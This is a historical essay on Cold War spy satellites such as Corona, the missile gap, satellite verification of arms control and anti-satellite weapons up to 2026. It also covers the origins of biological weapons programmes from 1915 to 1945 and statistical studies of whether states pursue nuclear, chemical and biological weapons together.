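Killian and Land, by then on Eisenhower's board of intelligence advisers, doubted that WS-117L could scan film in orbit and radio down pictures sharp enough to use. NRO's *CORONA*, a history by the agency that runs American spy satellites, reports that their board told the president in October 1957 that he needed something faster. In December the two men met General Schriever, who headed both the ICBM programme and WS-117L, and the three agreed to split off the simplest part of the satellite project, a satellite that would send its film back to Earth. Eisenhower approved the satellite, called Corona, in February 1958. Because newspapers had already linked WS-117L with spying, he had the Air Force pretend to cancel the film project and secretly gave it to the CIA.

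A Thor missile with an upper stage carried Corona into a polar orbit about 100 nautical miles up. As the Earth turned underneath, each pass covered a new strip of ground. A panoramic camera photographed the strip, and the exposed film wound into a capsule, which separated from the satellite and fell back into the atmosphere behind a heat shield. The designers could draw on research into missile warheads, which had to survive the same heat. After the capsule opened its parachute over the Pacific, an aircraft tried to hook it out of the air. If the crew missed, the capsule floated long enough for a ship to find it. According to UC Santa Barbara's *America's First Satellite Surveillance*, a plug of salt dissolved after two days and sank the capsule, so that nobody else could pick up the film.

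The first twelve Corona missions failed, and the thirteenth, a test, carried no film. The next one, on 18 August 1960, returned 3,000 feet of film covering 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country and more than all the U-2 flights of the previous four years had covered. The U-2 took much sharper pictures. The first Corona camera could make out nothing smaller than about 40 feet across, which was enough to find a launch site with its roads and railway but not to study the missile. But the United States could no longer fly the U-2 over the Soviet Union, which had shot one down that May.

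Corona was meant as a stopgap, but it flew 145 missions over twelve years. Its last cameras could resolve objects of 5 to 7 feet. By 1972 a single mission could last nineteen days and photograph 8.4 million square nautical miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*.

The Soviet Union ordered its own photographic satellite, Zenit, in May 1959, before Corona had returned any film. Sergei Korolev, who designed the R-7, built Zenit and the capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961 from the same basic design, and the military satellite helped him win support for human spaceflight. Zenit first reached orbit in April 1962, under the generic name Kosmos 4. Because the R-7 could lift nearly five tonnes, Korolev could bring back the cameras as well as the film, in a sphere that parachuted onto Soviet soil.

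### The end of the missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs. This imagined lead became known as the missile gap. On 1 August 1960, less than three weeks before Corona's first success, the American intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate of Soviet capabilities. The State Department's text, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, acknowledges that the agencies could not positively identify a single operational launch site and had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were building missiles. The agencies therefore reasoned partly from what a Soviet planner ought to want, and they reached very different answers from one another.

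| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The 1960 figures for 1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force, which would have received much of the money to close a gap, gave the highest number each time. This doesn't prove bad faith, but the services were free to disagree because nobody could check their numbers.

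The September 1961 estimate contained a "sharp downward revision". Censors have removed most references to its sources, but the surviving text, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, shows how the analysts reasoned. They knew what the launch pads at the Soviet test range looked like, and could now recognise similar ones elsewhere. They had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty. Only a camera that could search whole regions could have let them rule out so many places.

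The NRO credits Corona, but it has an interest in doing so. Other evidence was coming in from intercepted signals and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who began spying for Britain and the United States that spring. Even the new estimate was probably too high, since the Soviet Union had finished only a handful of launch pads for the cumbersome R-7 missile.

President Johnson believed that the satellite pictures had saved money. In 1967 he told a group of educators and officials that the United States had been building things it did not need, and that "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". The missile race had produced a technology that eased some of the fear behind it. But the American build-up continued. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, ordered more missiles in early 1961 and kept most of those plans after the gap had vanished. The force levelled off at 1,054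 ICBMs later in the decade, well below what some Air Force generals had wanted.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union, which exposed years of Soviet boasting. Historians often count this weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs as fast as it could, and had an estimated 1,527 launchers by October 1972, according to a US intelligence paper published by The Black Vault. American analysts could see in photographs what the Soviets had built, but had to guess what they would build next. Their forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low, as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges.

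### Counting silos

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. In 1962 Soviet diplomats tried to have the United Nations outlaw spying from space as well. They dropped the demand the following year, once the Soviet Zenit satellites were flying and each government could photograph the other's territory without permission.

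In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase that referred mainly to satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide weapons from them. Corona flew its last mission the day before the signing, after newer American satellites had taken over its work.

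The negotiators based the limits on what satellites could detect. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and takes many months to build, and a field of silos looks nothing like a civilian launch centre. Satellites could not detect missiles stored in warehouses or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The agreement therefore limited launchers but not stored missiles or warheads.

The CIA says Corona and its successors made such agreements possible. Without satellites, the two sides would have needed inspectors, whom Moscow had refused for years. But satellites alone were not enough. The United States had good pictures of Soviet missile sites for a decade before the agreement, and Moscow accepted limits only when it had caught up in numbers.

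### Better targets and weapons against satellites

Photographs used to count missiles can also be used to target them. The September 1961 estimate found that most or all of the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles stood at fixed sites without protection from a nuclear blast. American analysts had previously thought the missiles were moved around, but they had now firmly identified about fifty of the sites. That month Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, circulated a study of how a small force of American bombers might destroy the Soviet long-range forces in a surprise attack. Such a plan was conceivable only because there seemed to be so few targets and the Air Force knew where many of them were.

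Reconnaissance also made missiles more accurate in effect, because a missile cannot hit a target that is in the wrong place on the map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all missiles land within one mile of the point they are aimed at, and that the map is wrong by a similar amount. The two errors combine to

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 miles

The formula used earlier for Atlas gives a warhead that destroys everything within a mile a 29 per cent chance of success. A perfect map would raise that to 50 per cent without any change to the missile. Reconnaissance satellites are therefore a complement to missiles, because better maps make the missiles a government already owns more effective.

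Countries develop weapons to attack satellites that can find targets. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation dates the first anti-satellite tests to 1959 for the United States, 1963 for the Soviet Union, 2007 for China and 2019 for India. The American test came before either the United States or the Soviet Union had a working spy satellite. American officials worried at least as much about bombs in orbit, which never appeared in the form they feared.

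Early American anti-satellite weapons were adapted from existing missiles. The army modified its Nike-Zeus interceptor to attack satellites, and the Air Force kept nuclear-armed Thors on a Pacific island for the same purpose. In July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, another Thor carried a 1.4-megaton bomb to a height of 400 kilometres. Radiation from the explosion crippled several satellites over the following months, including American and British ones. A nuclear weapon aimed at one satellite could therefore disable others, including the attacker's own. The Soviet Union instead developed a non-nuclear interceptor that would enter orbit, approach its target and explode beside it.

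Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union deployed anti-satellite weapons on a large scale, and their 1972 promise not to interfere with satellites gave both some protection. Talks in the late 1970s on banning the weapons failed. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also ram it, and negotiators had no good way to tell one purpose from the other.

### The race to the Moon

The Moon race used many of the same rockets and engineers, but had a different motive. Hatz cites the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who uses the US-Soviet space race to show how prestige can drive competition in technology. Prestige depends on an audience, and the American government televised its Moon landings. It hid Corona behind a fictitious science programme called Discoverer, which suggests that it was not seeking prestige from the satellite pictures.

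Kennedy's papers support Barnhart's emphasis. On 20 April 1961, eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked his vice-president whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The following year he told the head of NASA, the civilian space agency, that he was not that interested in space and that only the competition justified such spending. The Saturn V, which NASA built to reach the Moon, was far bigger than any rocket needed to carry a weapon.

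The Soviet Union responded in August 1964, three years after Kennedy announced his goal, when its government committed itself to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon. This was a true race, but the missile race only partly explains it. Missiles supplied the rockets for Sputnik and Gagarin, but those flights mattered because the two countries were also competing for the world's admiration. The Moon race also had an end point, and American spending fell even before Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon in 1969. Reconnaissance continued because there were always more missile silos to photograph.

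### Weapons in orbit in 2026

At least thirteen countries now have or are developing some means of attacking satellites or disrupting their signals, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). In war, armed forces have used only methods that destroy nothing in orbit, such as jamming. In *The Counterspace Surge*, Samson and Brett (2026) count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the first three years of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Weapons tests, however, have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

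The larger powers are going further. In September the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States had weapons in orbit, but he did not say what kind (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). In late October China tested its own orbital weapon. The first accounts described part of a system for attacking other satellites, but AsiaOne's *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said that China launched a missile from the ground and tried to hit it in flight with a projectile fired from a satellite.

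If they are right, the competition has returned to missiles. The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit for its own missile shield, Golden Dome, and Samson and Brett report that it has awarded at least one contract for prototypes. China may be responding to that plan, or it may have started earlier for its own reasons, and no public evidence settles which.

Russia may be preparing something closer to Starfish Prime. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reports that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). According to *How China’s space weapons could threaten America* (Cook, 2026), several German news outlets have reported a NATO assessment that Russia plans a launch before the end of the year. More than 16,000 working satellites now occupy low orbit, so the damage could be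 far greater than in 1962. A 1967 treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

Each government blames the others. In a statement to Trevithick and Altman (2026), published in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, a Pentagon official cited the Chinese test as the reason the United States needs its Space Force. A Chinese military commentator quoted in *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026) compared Washington to a thief shouting "stop the thief". The purpose of much of the equipment is also unclear. Two Chinese satellites docked repeatedly in 2025, apparently to practise refuelling, which could extend the life of a weather satellite or help a weapon chase its target. Clayton Swope, who helps write an annual assessment of space threats for CSIS, a Washington research institute, said at its May event that Americans find it hard not to see a weapon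 in every new capability, but that some of these projects may never become weapons.

### Would spy satellites have come anyway?

The United States would probably have built reconnaissance satellites without the missile race, but later. The U-2 spy plane is the best evidence that the demand for surveillance did not depend on missiles. Eisenhower approved it in 1954, when Americans feared Soviet bombers, and its pictures soon showed that the Soviets had fewer bombers than the Air Force had thought. A government that had built a special aircraft to look inside the Soviet Union would have wanted a replacement after the Soviets learned to shoot it down.

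The missile scare did more to speed up satellite reconnaissance than to start it. WS-117L had been under way for over two years when Sputnik flew, and Eisenhower approved a crash programme four months afterwards. This timing slightly overstates Sputnik's influence, because Killian and Land also had unrelated technical doubts about WS-117L. Still, the NRO's account says they thought the project too slow for the Soviet threat, and by the end of 1957 that threat was above all the missile.

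Missiles made the largest difference by providing rockets that could also launch satellites. In 1946, anyone who wanted a satellite would have had to pay for the rocket too, and nobody was willing to. By 1958 the Air Force had the Thor, which it had developed to carry a warhead. By contrast, Vanguard, the launcher for Washington's scientific satellite, was based on a research rocket. Washington chose it partly to avoid disturbing the missile programmes, and the first satellite it put into orbit weighed about three pounds. In the earlier inequality, Soviet missiles raised the value of a spy satellite and American missiles cut its cost, and the cut in cost is much harder to explain by general hostility.

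Other countries support this reading only in part. Britain had nuclear weapons and good reason to fear Soviet missiles, but relied on American pictures instead of building photographic satellites during the Cold War. Japan had no missiles of this kind, but decided to build spy satellites within months of a North Korean rocket flying over it in 1998. A rival's missiles can evidently be enough to make a country build spy satellites, unless an ally will supply the pictures.

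Reconnaissance programmes show the least evidence of one side reacting to the other's work in the same field. Zenit followed Corona closely, but Moscow had ordered it before Corona worked, and had its own reasons to want maps and the locations of targets. Each side built camera satellites mainly because of the other's missiles and bases, and would have wanted them even if the other had none. Anti-satellite weapons come closer to a race because their value depends on what the rival has put into orbit, although the American programme began in response to an imagined threat.

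## From chemical to biological weapons, 1915 to 1945

Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War but hardly used germs. Smart's *History of Chemical and Biological Warfare* attributes about a million of the war's 26 million casualties to gas and records none from germ warfare. Yet by 1945 at least seven governments had worked on biological weapons, which use living organisms or the poisons they make to spread disease.

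Chemical and biological weapons are adjacent fields because soldiers need protection from both, armies have often put the same office in charge of both, and treaties tend to ban them together. Competition in chemical weapons may therefore have led to competition in biological ones. But bacteriology was advancing quickly at the time, and the two world wars might have led states to develop biological weapons anyway.

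### Bacteriology and sabotage

In 1876 the German doctor Robert Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax. By 1912 he, his students and their competitors abroad had identified the microbes behind typhoid, cholera, plague and many other diseases, and had learned to grow them in the laboratory. *The Role of Scientific Discovery in the Establishment of the First Biological Weapons Programmes* (Davison, 2005) traces the first biological weapons to this work. The work was medical and soon produced vaccines and treatments, but anyone who could grow a microbe to study a disease could also grow it to spread one. Louis Pasteur, Koch's French counterpart, tried infecting rabbits on his estate to find a way to control those overrunning Australia. So the idea of causing disease on purpose existed well before the gas attacks of the First World War.

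Germany began using bacteria as a weapon in 1915. The Allies were buying horses and mules from neutral countries, and the German army's General Staff sent agents to infect the animals before they were shipped. In April that year Anton Dilger, an American-born doctor with German parents, carried cultures to the United States and grew more in the basement of a house near Washington. Other agents worked in Romania, Spain, Norway and Argentina. In Norway they targeted reindeer, which the British were using to carry arms to Russia. The Norwegian police seized some of the infected bait, and in 1998 scientists found the bacteria in it still alive.

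Nobody knows how much harm the campaign did, because one of the diseases, glanders, was already common. More than 58,000 French army horses probably caught it naturally during the war.

Germany's first successful gas attack, at Ypres in Belgium, took place on 22 April 1915, the month Dilger went to America. Gas therefore cannot have prompted the first germ programme. Nor did it make Germany's leaders much more willing to use germs on people. In 1916 they refused two requests to do so, for moral and technical reasons, although their army had been gassing soldiers for a year. *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2024) adds that attacking animals allowed Germany to disrupt Allied supplies without breaking the Hague Convention of 1907, which prohibited poison.

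France ran a smaller sabotage programme of its own. The British considered germ warfare but judged it infeasible. By 1918 the Americans had learned of the German campaign, and they briefly studied a plant poison in case they wanted to retaliate.

### Chemists, doctors and their institutions

After the war, several governments studied germs as weapons more systematically, often involving people who worked on gas. The French government asked André Trillat, director of the Naval Chemical Research Laboratory, to assess the military potential of germs. His 1922 report started the French biological weapons programme.

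This seems to be only partly a case of a chemical laboratory expanding into a neighbouring field, because Trillat had been publishing research on the airborne spread of disease since 1918. He also considered germs a different sort of weapon from gas, slower to take effect and useful against more distant targets. The commission that followed his report had expertise that no gas programme could have supplied. It drew on the country's best microbiologists, including Émile Roux, who ran the Pasteur Institute, and his deputy Albert Calmette, who was then developing a vaccine against tuberculosis.

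The Soviet Union joined the two fields most closely. In 1925 it made a new Military Chemical Agency, headed by Yakov Fishman, responsible for both. Three years later Fishman reported, based on early experiments, that biological warfare was feasible. The agency planned and directed the work and held some of the trials at a gas-testing ground, but medical institutes and universities did much of the research. In the late 1930s Stalin's purges crippled the programme. Dozens of leading microbiologists were shot or imprisoned, and Fishman was not freed until 1954.

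Britain's War Department founded Porton Down, in the south of England, in March 1916 as a testing ground for gas. Dstl, the government laboratory now on the site, dates the start of biological research there to 1940. The new biological group could use Porton's land, security and experience of dangerous trials, but its leader, Paul Fildes, was a bacteriologist from outside the gas establishment. In 1943 British scientists tested anthrax on Gruinard, a Scottish island that the government did not decontaminate until 1986.

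Japan's biological weapons programme grew out of military medicine. Its founder, Shiro Ishii, was an army doctor who became professor of immunology at the Army Medical School in Tokyo in 1930.

| Country | Start of organised work | First body in charge | Part played by gas establishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1915 | Army General Staff | None evident |
| France | 1922 | Commission of scientists | Director of a naval chemical laboratory wrote the founding report |
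| Soviet Union | 1925 | Military Chemical Agency | In charge from the start |
| Japan | Early 1930s | Army doctors | Separate |
| Britain | 1936 | Defence subcommittee | Housed the laboratory from 1940 |
| United States | 1941 | Committee of biologists | Built the main research centre in 1943, in full charge by 1944 |

Gas warfare establishments lowered the cost of several biological weapons programmes, but they helped to start one only in the Soviet Union and, to a lesser extent, in France.

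### The Geneva Protocol

Diplomacy over chemical weapons also drew attention to biological ones. In 1925 governments met in Geneva to discuss the arms trade and ended up agreeing to ban the use of chemical weapons in war. *Chemical and biological weapons* (Tuovinen, Grunden and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting Geneva Protocol as largely a response to the gas attacks of the First World War. The Polish delegation asked for the ban to cover "bacteriological methods of warfare" as well, and the other delegates agreed. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, this made the protocol the first international agreement to treat biological weapons as a separate category.

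The Protocol banned only the use of these weapons. A government could still develop and store them, and many signatories reserved the right to use them against anyone who used them first. A state that wanted to be able to retaliate therefore had a reason to keep a laboratory running.

The ban may even have increased interest in biological weapons. Davison reports that people in Japan took it as confirmation that germs were useful in war, and that it encouraged the country's ambitions. George Merck, who headed an American drug company and directed the US programme during the Second World War, thought the effect was more general. *Offensive Capability and Potential Usage* (Chagares, 2022) quotes a 1946 document in which he wrote that the restriction had probably "produced an even greater interest in the subject".

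If the 1925 Geneva ban drew attention to biological weapons, then chemical weapons encouraged interest in them by an odd route, since governments would not have been negotiating about germs alone. But the evidence is thin. Merck was guessing about other people's motives twenty years later. Ishii became interested in the mid-to-late 1920s, which fits, but he had other arguments. In 1928 he began a two-year tour of foreign research centres, including some in the United States, and came home believing that all the major powers were secretly working on biological weapons. He was wrong about the United States, though probably right about the Soviet Union.

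The Protocol had the opposite effect in France. Davison attributes the small amount of French research between 1927 and 1934 to the government's commitment to the treaty. The Protocol cannot have started the French programme, because Trillat's report came three years earlier.

Ishii's programme was by far the largest of the period. It employed more than 10,000 people, mostly in occupied Manchuria, where his staff deliberately infected prisoners and killed thousands of them. His units also spread disease in China from 1939 to 1942, and Smart reports that plague killed 500 villagers around the city of Ningbo alone. Even so, Davison concludes that the programme never produced an effective weapon, partly because it was badly organised and so secretive that its specialists could not share what they learned.

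### The German programme that hardly existed

Trillat's 1922 report stressed intelligence about German research, but Germany was doing very little. Davison, relying on the historian Erhard Geissler, describes Germany's work between the wars as sporadic and largely unsupported by its leaders. Some of Germany's interest came from worry about the French and the Soviets.

In July 1934 the British journalist Wickham Steed published an article based on what he said were secret German documents. They described German agents releasing harmless bacteria in the Paris Metro and the London Underground to see how far germs would travel. Germany denied the allegation, and nobody has shown that the documents were genuine.

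Several governments acted on the story anyway. The French carried out their own experiments in the Metro and in 1935 reconvened their commission after a twelve-year gap. Steed's story was not the only reason, since relations with Germany were getting worse. British officials consulted three eminent scientists, who were cautious about the documents but agreed that the Underground was vulnerable. In 1936 the government set up a subcommittee on bacteriological warfare. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* dates an offensive British programme to 1934, but according to Davison, Britain was only making inquiries until after the war began. In Canada, Frederick Banting, one of the discoverers of insulin, began warning his government about biological attack in 1937 and later pressed for the means to retaliate. Decades later, Smart's chapter in an American military medical textbook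 still lists the Metro tests among Germany's reported activities.

France had justified its biological weapons research by pointing to a German programme that barely existed. In 1940 Germany defeated France and captured records of the French programme. Heinrich Kliewe, a leading German bacteriologist, studied them and concluded that biological warfare was practical. The French research helped persuade Germany to begin a programme, and Germany opened its first dedicated laboratories the same year.

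Germany's biological weapons programme did not get far. In 1942 Hitler banned all biological weapons work except research on defence. Some offensive research continued under the label of defence, and the SS pursued more in defiance of the order, but few scientists took part. The Allies had learned to expect a biological weapons programme from Germany, and they went on believing that it was well ahead of them. They had almost no idea how large the Japanese programme was, even though it was killing people.

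### Did intelligence start the American programme?

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*, doubt that fear of rivals explains as much as this history suggests. They accept that the Allies wanted to be able to retaliate against Germany, but argue that influential scientists were decisive in creating several of the programmes, often with only a vague idea of how an army would use the weapons. They say American officials used poor intelligence about Germany to justify their programme, but did not start it because of that intelligence. The historian Barton Bernstein, as Chagares summarises him, argued that a false belief in German capability drove the American programme. Cross and Carus also cite Bernstein, on the influence of the scientists.

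The American record is detailed enough to test both views. For twenty years, American experts argued against biological weapons. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, set up in 1918 to handle gas, had strong reasons to want a new mission. It was down to 64 regular officers in 1923 and researched ways to kill boll weevils to show that it was useful. Yet its chief, Amos Fries, turned down proposals for germ research and wrote in 1926 that nobody knew an effective way to use germs in war. In 1933 Leon Fox, an army doctor, called the technical difficulties "practically insurmountable". Officials and health experts who met in September 1939 thought the threat to the United States was minimal, and most of the scientists at another meeting in 1940 agreed.

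Opinion changed in 1941. By February the army's medical branch had a report that a Japanese microbiologist, Ryoichi Naito, had asked the Rockefeller Institute in New York for yellow fever virus. He said it was for a vaccine, but Japan had no yellow fever. The institute refused, and another man then offered one of its scientists money for a sample. Reports about other countries were also arriving. Merck admits in *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, his account for the Secretary of War, that the evidence about foreign research rested largely on rumour.

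In July the army's Surgeon General proposed a committee of scientists. The Chemical Warfare Service set up a division for biological research in September, according to a chronology by Merck quoted by the University of Oxford. On 1 October Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate, as the government's scientific advisers had recommended. Scientists, army doctors, gas officers and Stimson's staff were all involved from early on. Merck, whom Cross and Carus name among the important advocates, became director only after President Roosevelt approved the programme in May 1942.

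The academy's committee reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible". Without relying on evidence that Germany or Japan was preparing an attack, it advised the government to assume that a nation at war would use any method that seemed to offer an advantage, and to prepare accordingly. American estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960 rested partly on similar reasoning.

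Stimson passed the committee's warnings to Roosevelt in April. He called biological warfare "dirty business" but thought the country must be ready. He recommended a civilian agency, partly so that the public would not suspect the War Department of planning to use germs. He acknowledged that nobody could prepare a defence without studying how to attack, so the programme would produce offensive knowledge whatever its purpose. He added that American reprisals with germs were no more out of the question than reprisals with gas. The country already kept gas, a forbidden weapon, for retaliation, which made it easier to propose doing the same with germs.

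Once the programme existed, its managers looked for evidence of an enemy programme. John Marquand, a popular novelist who had become the agency's head of intelligence, led the search. When it found very little, the managers concluded that the intelligence services did not know what to look for. The army alerted its attachés and commanders abroad, and when that failed too, Marquand went overseas to consult intelligence officers. Doctors also tested the blood of captured enemy soldiers for signs that they had been vaccinated against likely weapons. Nobody seems to have considered that there might be little to find in Germany, or at least Merck does not mention it.

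In December 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, reported that Germany might be planning to attack Britain with germs. Merck calls the intelligence "meager and inconclusive", but a committee under him judged such an attack feasible, and his agency urged the War Department to take more responsibility. By the summer of 1944 the Chemical Warfare Service was running the research. The whole programme employed about 4,000 people and cost more than $40 million during the war.

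Cross and Carus are right that intelligence about Germany was too weak to have started the programme by itself. But scientists' ambition is not a sufficient explanation either, because most of the experts consulted before 1941 had been sceptical, and no great discovery in bacteriology came between the meeting of 1940 and the report of February 1942. By then the United States was at war with Germany and Japan, and a mistake about either country would have been far more dangerous. Chagares quotes a 1943 memorandum in which Stimson described the programme as "more for the benefit of consulting scientists than for the armed services". This supports Cross and Carus on who was running the programme, as does Vogel's finding that prominent microbiologists organised the wartime research, but the memorandum is weaker evidence about why the government agreed to fund it.

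The intelligence had more influence on the programme's later growth. A doubtful report from 1943 helped move the programme from a civilian agency into the army. Merck, writing for his superior, had an interest in making the work look prudent and defensive, but he is unlikely to have invented the weakness of his own evidence.

### What gas contributed

Gas warfare seems to have played only a small role, judging by the dates. The first germ programme began at the same time as large-scale gas warfare, and the later ones were spread over two decades. France revived its research in 1935, as relations with Germany worsened, and the British and American laboratories opened during the Second World War. Fear of war, which also drove spending on aircraft and tanks, explains those dates better than developments in gas warfare do. The Soviet agency of 1925 is the main exception.

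The surviving arguments also give little sign that chemical and biological weapons were complements. Trillat cited German germ research, the American committee argued from the nature of war, and Stimson mentioned gas only as a precedent for reprisals. None of them claimed that having gas made germ weapons more valuable.

Comparing countries is more informative. A strong gas programme was evidently a poor predictor of a strong germ programme. Germany led the world in chemical weapons. Its chemists discovered the first nerve agent in 1936, and it was building a plant to make nerve agents by 1939. Yet it did little work on germ weapons, even though its biological research was part of its gas organisations until 1940. The American gas service did not pursue germ weapons for two decades. Japan built the largest germ programme through its army doctors. But all three countries worked on gas, so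 the comparison does not show what a state without a gas programme would have done.

The rivals were in a race in the sense that they reacted to one another, though often to programmes that were small or imaginary. Merck's account suggests that their suspicion came from Germany's earlier use of germs rather than from gas warfare. He says that discussion of germ warfare between the wars rested largely on the established fact that German agents had infected animals in 1915 and after.

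Gas still made some difference to the biological programs. Without a Military Chemical Agency, the Soviet Union would probably have started its program later. Britain and the United States would have had to find other places to work and other officers to run the trials, which might have delayed them by months in a war that lasted less than six years. In Japan, Ishii could not have pointed to the Geneva Protocol, but he would still have believed that his rivals were ahead of him.

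## Do nuclear, chemical and biological programmes move together?

Before 1945, a country's chemical weapons programme did not reliably predict whether it would work on biological weapons. But that evidence comes from only a few governments, and nuclear weapons appeared only at the end of the period. Political scientists have studied the decades since by comparing nearly every country, year by year, to find out whether a state with one kind of programme is more likely to start another.

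The main study tests the "poor man's atomic bomb" thesis, which holds that governments want chemical and biological weapons as a cheap alternative to nuclear ones. If the weapons are substitutes in this way, governments still trying to build nuclear weapons should be unusually interested in chemical and biological ones, while governments that already have nuclear weapons should have little interest in them.

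The phrase dates from the 1940s and became common in Washington in the 1980s, after Iraq began using gas against Iran. In 1989 the CIA director, William Webster, told the Senate that as many as 20 states might be developing chemical weapons and at least 10 were working on biological ones. Two years later Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, predicted that 30 countries would have chemical weapons by 2000.

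*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Biejan Poor Toulabi's 2021 doctoral dissertation, argues that such warnings were badly exaggerated. Poor Toulabi found only one national leader who had publicly used the phrase: Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, who said in 1988 that Iran should at least consider these weapons. Iraq had been gassing Iranians for five years by then, so Poor Toulabi reads the speech as an argument for being able to retaliate in kind.

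### The first statistical test

Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, recorded whether each country was pursuing or already possessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in each year from 1945 to 2000. They then estimated how a country's chance of starting to pursue one type in a given year varied with its other programmes.

Statisticians report such estimates as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the chance of an event in one group, at any given time, divided by the chance in another. In an invented example, a country without a chemical programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a biological one in any year. If the hazard ratio for having a chemical programme is 5, a country with one has a 5 in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the chance is about 1 per cent without a chemical programme and 5 per cent with one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means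 a lower chance.

Horowitz and Narang found that states tended to pursue nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. In their basic model, a state pursuing nuclear weapons was about eight times as likely as other states to start pursuing chemical weapons, and about twice as likely to start pursuing biological ones. A state pursuing chemical weapons was about fifteen times as likely to start pursuing biological ones. But the estimated chance that a state that already had nuclear weapons would start pursuing either of the other types was practically zero. They concluded that countries with nuclear weapons lose interest in chemical and biological ones and sometimes give them up.

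They describe the weapons as complements at the pursuit stage, meaning that states tend to seek them together. This is a looser meaning than the one used so far, since a common cause such as a war could produce the same pattern.

### Who actually had these weapons?

The test depends on knowing which states had programmes, which governments hide. When sources disagreed, Horowitz and Narang preferred information from the US government because it presumably reflected intelligence. Poor Toulabi checked their sources and found many of them weak. For about a dozen countries, Horowitz and Narang relied mainly or entirely on a list from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The office's staff had warned that the list was "in no way to be considered authoritative". Horowitz and Narang also recorded Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, while citing the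 official American report that found Iraq had destroyed them in 1991.

Poor Toulabi traced the allegations to their original sources where he could, added histories and inspectors' reports, and built a new dataset with roughly half as many programmes.

| Countries that | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
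| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |

Most of the countries he removed are in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Poor Toulabi (2023) repeated these criticisms of the data in a journal article, *The myth of the "poor man's atomic bomb"*.

American reports on Iran illustrate the problem. A report on the first half of 2000 stated that Iran had stockpiled several thousand tons of chemical weapons. The report on late 2003 said only that Iran "may have already stockpiled" them, and later reports did not mention a stockpile. Poor Toulabi concludes that Iran had chemical weapons only from 1987 to 1991, and he found no biological programme. *Iran Expected to Ramp Up Chemical, Biological Weapons Programs* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports an Israeli research centre's view that Iran may be expanding its work on chemical and biological weapons. This is plausible,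 because a country under pressure over its nuclear programme might well turn to them, but the earlier reports seemed plausible for the same reason.

Poor Toulabi's sceptical method guards against false alarms, but it will miss a programme that left no public evidence. He could not settle whether China had biological weapons or date the start of several chemical programmes. Besides raising false alarms, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet biological programme, as Cross and Carus note.

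### A wrong file and a missing group

Poor Toulabi also found problems in the statistics. Horowitz and Narang published their data in their article, in an online supplement and in the computer file they used for the calculations. The article and supplement nearly match, but the computer file has different dates for seven countries and omits the programmes of seven others, so it was probably an incomplete version. Poor Toulabi reproduced the published results from this file. When he used the data printed in the article instead, the link between nuclear pursuit and biological pursuit was no longer statistically significant, meaning it could easily have arisen by chance.

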